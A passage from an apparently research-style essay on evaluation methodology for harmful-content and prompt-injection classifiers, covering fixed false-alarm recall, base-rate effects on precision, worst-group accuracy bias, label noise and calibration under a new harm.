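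Every method needs access to the same clean texts. Most of Cheng and colleagues' baselines lacked this advantage. The learned-weights methods use the texts in the outer problem, while the other five can add them to the training set or fine-tune on them at the end.

The harmless text must also be the same. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a guard whose harmless training examples all contained words associated with harm. The guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary chatbot prompts a score near 1, so the threshold for ordinary prompts had to rise to 0.9995. As a result, recall, the share of harmful texts the guard catches, fell to 40%.

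Equal tuning means trying the same number of settings for each method. Sagawa and colleagues searched the same range of penalties and training lengths for all three of their methods. GroupDRO has an extra setting, the allowance for small groups, which they tuned at only one penalty strength to avoid giving GroupDRO an advantage.

Researchers should also state whether they used group labels to choose the final model, since using them made a large difference in Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' experiments. Reporting results with and without those labels would show how much a method's success depends on them.

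The full comparison of seven methods across 14 categories, with 20 settings and three random seeds, requires 5,880 training runs. Leaving out further categories to choose settings adds more. Training only a small classifier on fixed features makes this many runs feasible, and each of Fomin's logistic regressions took minutes.

Fomin also tested two kinds of reweighting, withholding each dataset in turn. Giving every training dataset equal total weight lowered average accuracy by 1.0 point, and balancing the types of attack lowered it by 0.8 points. This early evidence gives no reason to expect balancing alone to help with unfamiliar text, though neither method is GroupDRO and neither test withheld a harm topic.

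### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

One prompt-injection detector that Fomin tested, Deepset v2, caught 99.8% of direct harmful requests but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

An F1 score can hide a high false-alarm rate. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* tests a rule that judges an agent's step only by the name of the tool it uses. On 211 steps with tool names that had appeared in training, the rule had an F1 of 0.797 even though it flagged 64 of the 68 safe steps as unsafe. On 1,009 steps with new tool names, it flagged nothing, so it missed all 209 unsafe steps.

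An F1 score can also be misread as a detection rate. The lightweight guardrail paper describes its 62.2% on unseen copyright prompts as accuracy in the text, but its table lists it as an F1 score. If all of these prompts were unsafe, an F1 score of 62.2% means a recall of 45%, so the guard missed 55% of them rather than the 38% that an accuracy of 62.2% would imply.

It is clearer to fix the false-alarm rate and report recall. For a score $s(x)$ and an acceptable false-alarm rate $a$, the developer chooses the threshold $t$ so that

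$$P\big(s(x) > t \mid \text{harmless}\big) = a$$

and then reports

$$P\big(s(x) > t \mid \text{withheld harm}\big)$$

Setting the threshold requires only harmless texts, so the withheld harm can stay out of it.

The right value of $a$ depends on the base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 messages a day and 1% of them are harmful. The next table shows an imaginary classifier at three thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful.

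| False-alarm rate | Recall | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 500 | 99 | 83% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 80% | 800 | 990 | 45% | 98.8% |
| 5% | 92% | 920 | 4,950 | 16% | 95.0% |

If 1% of messages are harmful, and a classifier catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless messages, more than half of the messages it flags are harmless. It is also less accurate than a classifier that never flags anything, which would be right 99% of the time. If all the harmful messages were of a new kind and the classifier caught only 40% of them, its accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points.

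Precision on a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to precision in use. On Kang and colleagues' social media rules, the guards had an average precision of 0.701 and an average recall of 0.479. Half of the benchmark's texts are unsafe, so a guard with these averages would flag about 20% of harmless texts. If only 1% of texts were harmful, its precision would be about 2%.

Measuring the false-alarm rate also takes a large sample. If a classifier flags ten of 1,000 harmless texts, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. On the imaginary platform, that means between 540 and 1,800 false alarms a day.

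The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless text. At the same threshold, Fomin's classifiers flagged 0.4% of the prompts in a withheld set of ordinary instructions and 17.4% of the emails in a withheld set from Enron. Researchers should therefore measure the false-alarm rate again on the test's harmless texts instead of assuming that it stayed at $a$.

### The worst of 30 groups

Worst-group accuracy is biased downwards when groups are small. A test set of about 2,000 texts in 30 equal groups has 67 texts per group. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 80% in every group. The standard error of each group's measured accuracy is

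$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{67}} \approx 0.049$$

or 4.9 percentage points. The lowest of 30 such measurements falls, on average, about 2.04 standard errors below the true value, which is close to 70%. A researcher would then report a ten-point gap between the average and the worst group, although all the groups are equally easy.

| Texts per group | 95% margin for one group | Expected lowest of 30 |
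|---|---|---|
| 67 | ±9.6 points | 70% |
| 200 | ±5.5 points | 74% |
| 670 | ±3.0 points | 77% |
| 1,670 | ±1.9 points | 78% |

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for choosing the lowest group. If the classifier gets 47 of 67 texts right, the usual 95% interval is 58% to 80%. Allowing for the 30 groups that could have come last widens it to about 51% to 84%, which includes the true 80%. Sagawa and colleagues' standard deviations for worst-group accuracy, such as 1.1 points for GroupDRO on Waterbirds, also cover only the sampling error of one group.

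Larger groups are the best remedy but need many more labels. With 670 texts in each of 30 groups, or about 20,000 in total, the lowest score is still expected to be three points too low.

Merging the 30 groups into six of 335 texts takes less work and raises the expected lowest score to about 77%. However, merging a weak group with a strong one can hide the weak group's low score, so researchers should decide which groups to merge before they see any results.

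Another way to remove the bias is to divide the test set in half at random, find the worst group in one half and measure that group's accuracy in the other. In the example, this gives 80% on average. Averaging over many splits makes the estimate more stable, but it adds no new texts, so the confidence interval must still reflect the original sample size. If the groups' true accuracies differ, the group that scores worst in one half may not be the one with the lowest true accuracy, and the estimate will then be somewhat too high.

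A comparison of two methods should test both on the same texts and count only those on which they disagree. In a group of 67 texts, for example, GroupDRO might be right and balanced sampling wrong on nine, with the reverse on three. GroupDRO would then lead by nine percentage points, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

### When the reference labels are wrong

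A few wrong labels can lower measured recall when the false-alarm limit is low. With 10,000 texts labelled harmless and a limit of 1%, the classifier may flag at most 100 of them. If 50 are actually harmful and the classifier correctly gives them high scores, they use up half of that allowance. The threshold then has to rise, so measured recall falls.

Kumar and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini to label chatbot answers as harmful or safe, then labelled 200 of the answers themselves without seeing the model's labels. The two sets of labels matched on 93% of the answers. Of the 14 mismatches, 13 were harmful answers that the model had labelled safe. They conclude that their reported rates of harmful answers are slightly too low.

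The error could be larger than that. In the sample, 13 of the 100 "safe" verdicts were wrong, compared with 1 of the 100 "unsafe" verdicts. If those error rates held throughout the test, a reported harmful rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of about 22%. This estimate may be too high, because the sample included answers from chatbots without safety training, and "safe" verdicts on those answers may be wrong more often.

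Some labels are disputed rather than wrong, especially for a new harm that no policy defines yet. Researchers can write the definition before the test, collect more votes on test texts than on training texts, and report recall separately for unanimous and contested texts. The test votes should preferably come from annotators whose labels weren't used in training. Otherwise, a method that learns which annotators to trust may only be learning those annotators' habits.

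### Calibration on a new harm

If a classifier is well calibrated, about 30% of the texts it scores at 0.7 should be harmless, so researchers can't judge calibration from a test set that contains only the withheld harm. The test set needs a realistic mixture of harmless texts and texts with the withheld harm, and any temperature scaling must use data without that harm.

A change in the base rate alone can ruin calibration. If harmful texts make up a share $\pi$ of the training data and $\pi'$ of the traffic, a calibrated score $p$ should become $p'$, where

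$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If half of the training texts are harmful but only 1% of the traffic is, a score of 0.9 should be corrected to 0.08. The correction formula assumes that harmful texts and harmless texts each look the same as in training, which is false for an unseen harm. Applying the correction first therefore helps to separate the effect of the base rate from that of the new harm.

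The ranking of methods by calibration error can reverse depending on what their predictions are compared with. In Kohli's main comparison, which counted the majority vote as correct, soft labels had a higher error than majority labels. When he compared each class's probabilities with the annotators' vote shares instead, the error was 0.031 for soft labels and 0.090 for majority labels. The first measure may matter more to a platform deciding whether to remove a post, and the second to one that sends contested posts to human moderators. Researchers should choose the measure before the test, because choosing it afterwards would let them favour either set of labels.
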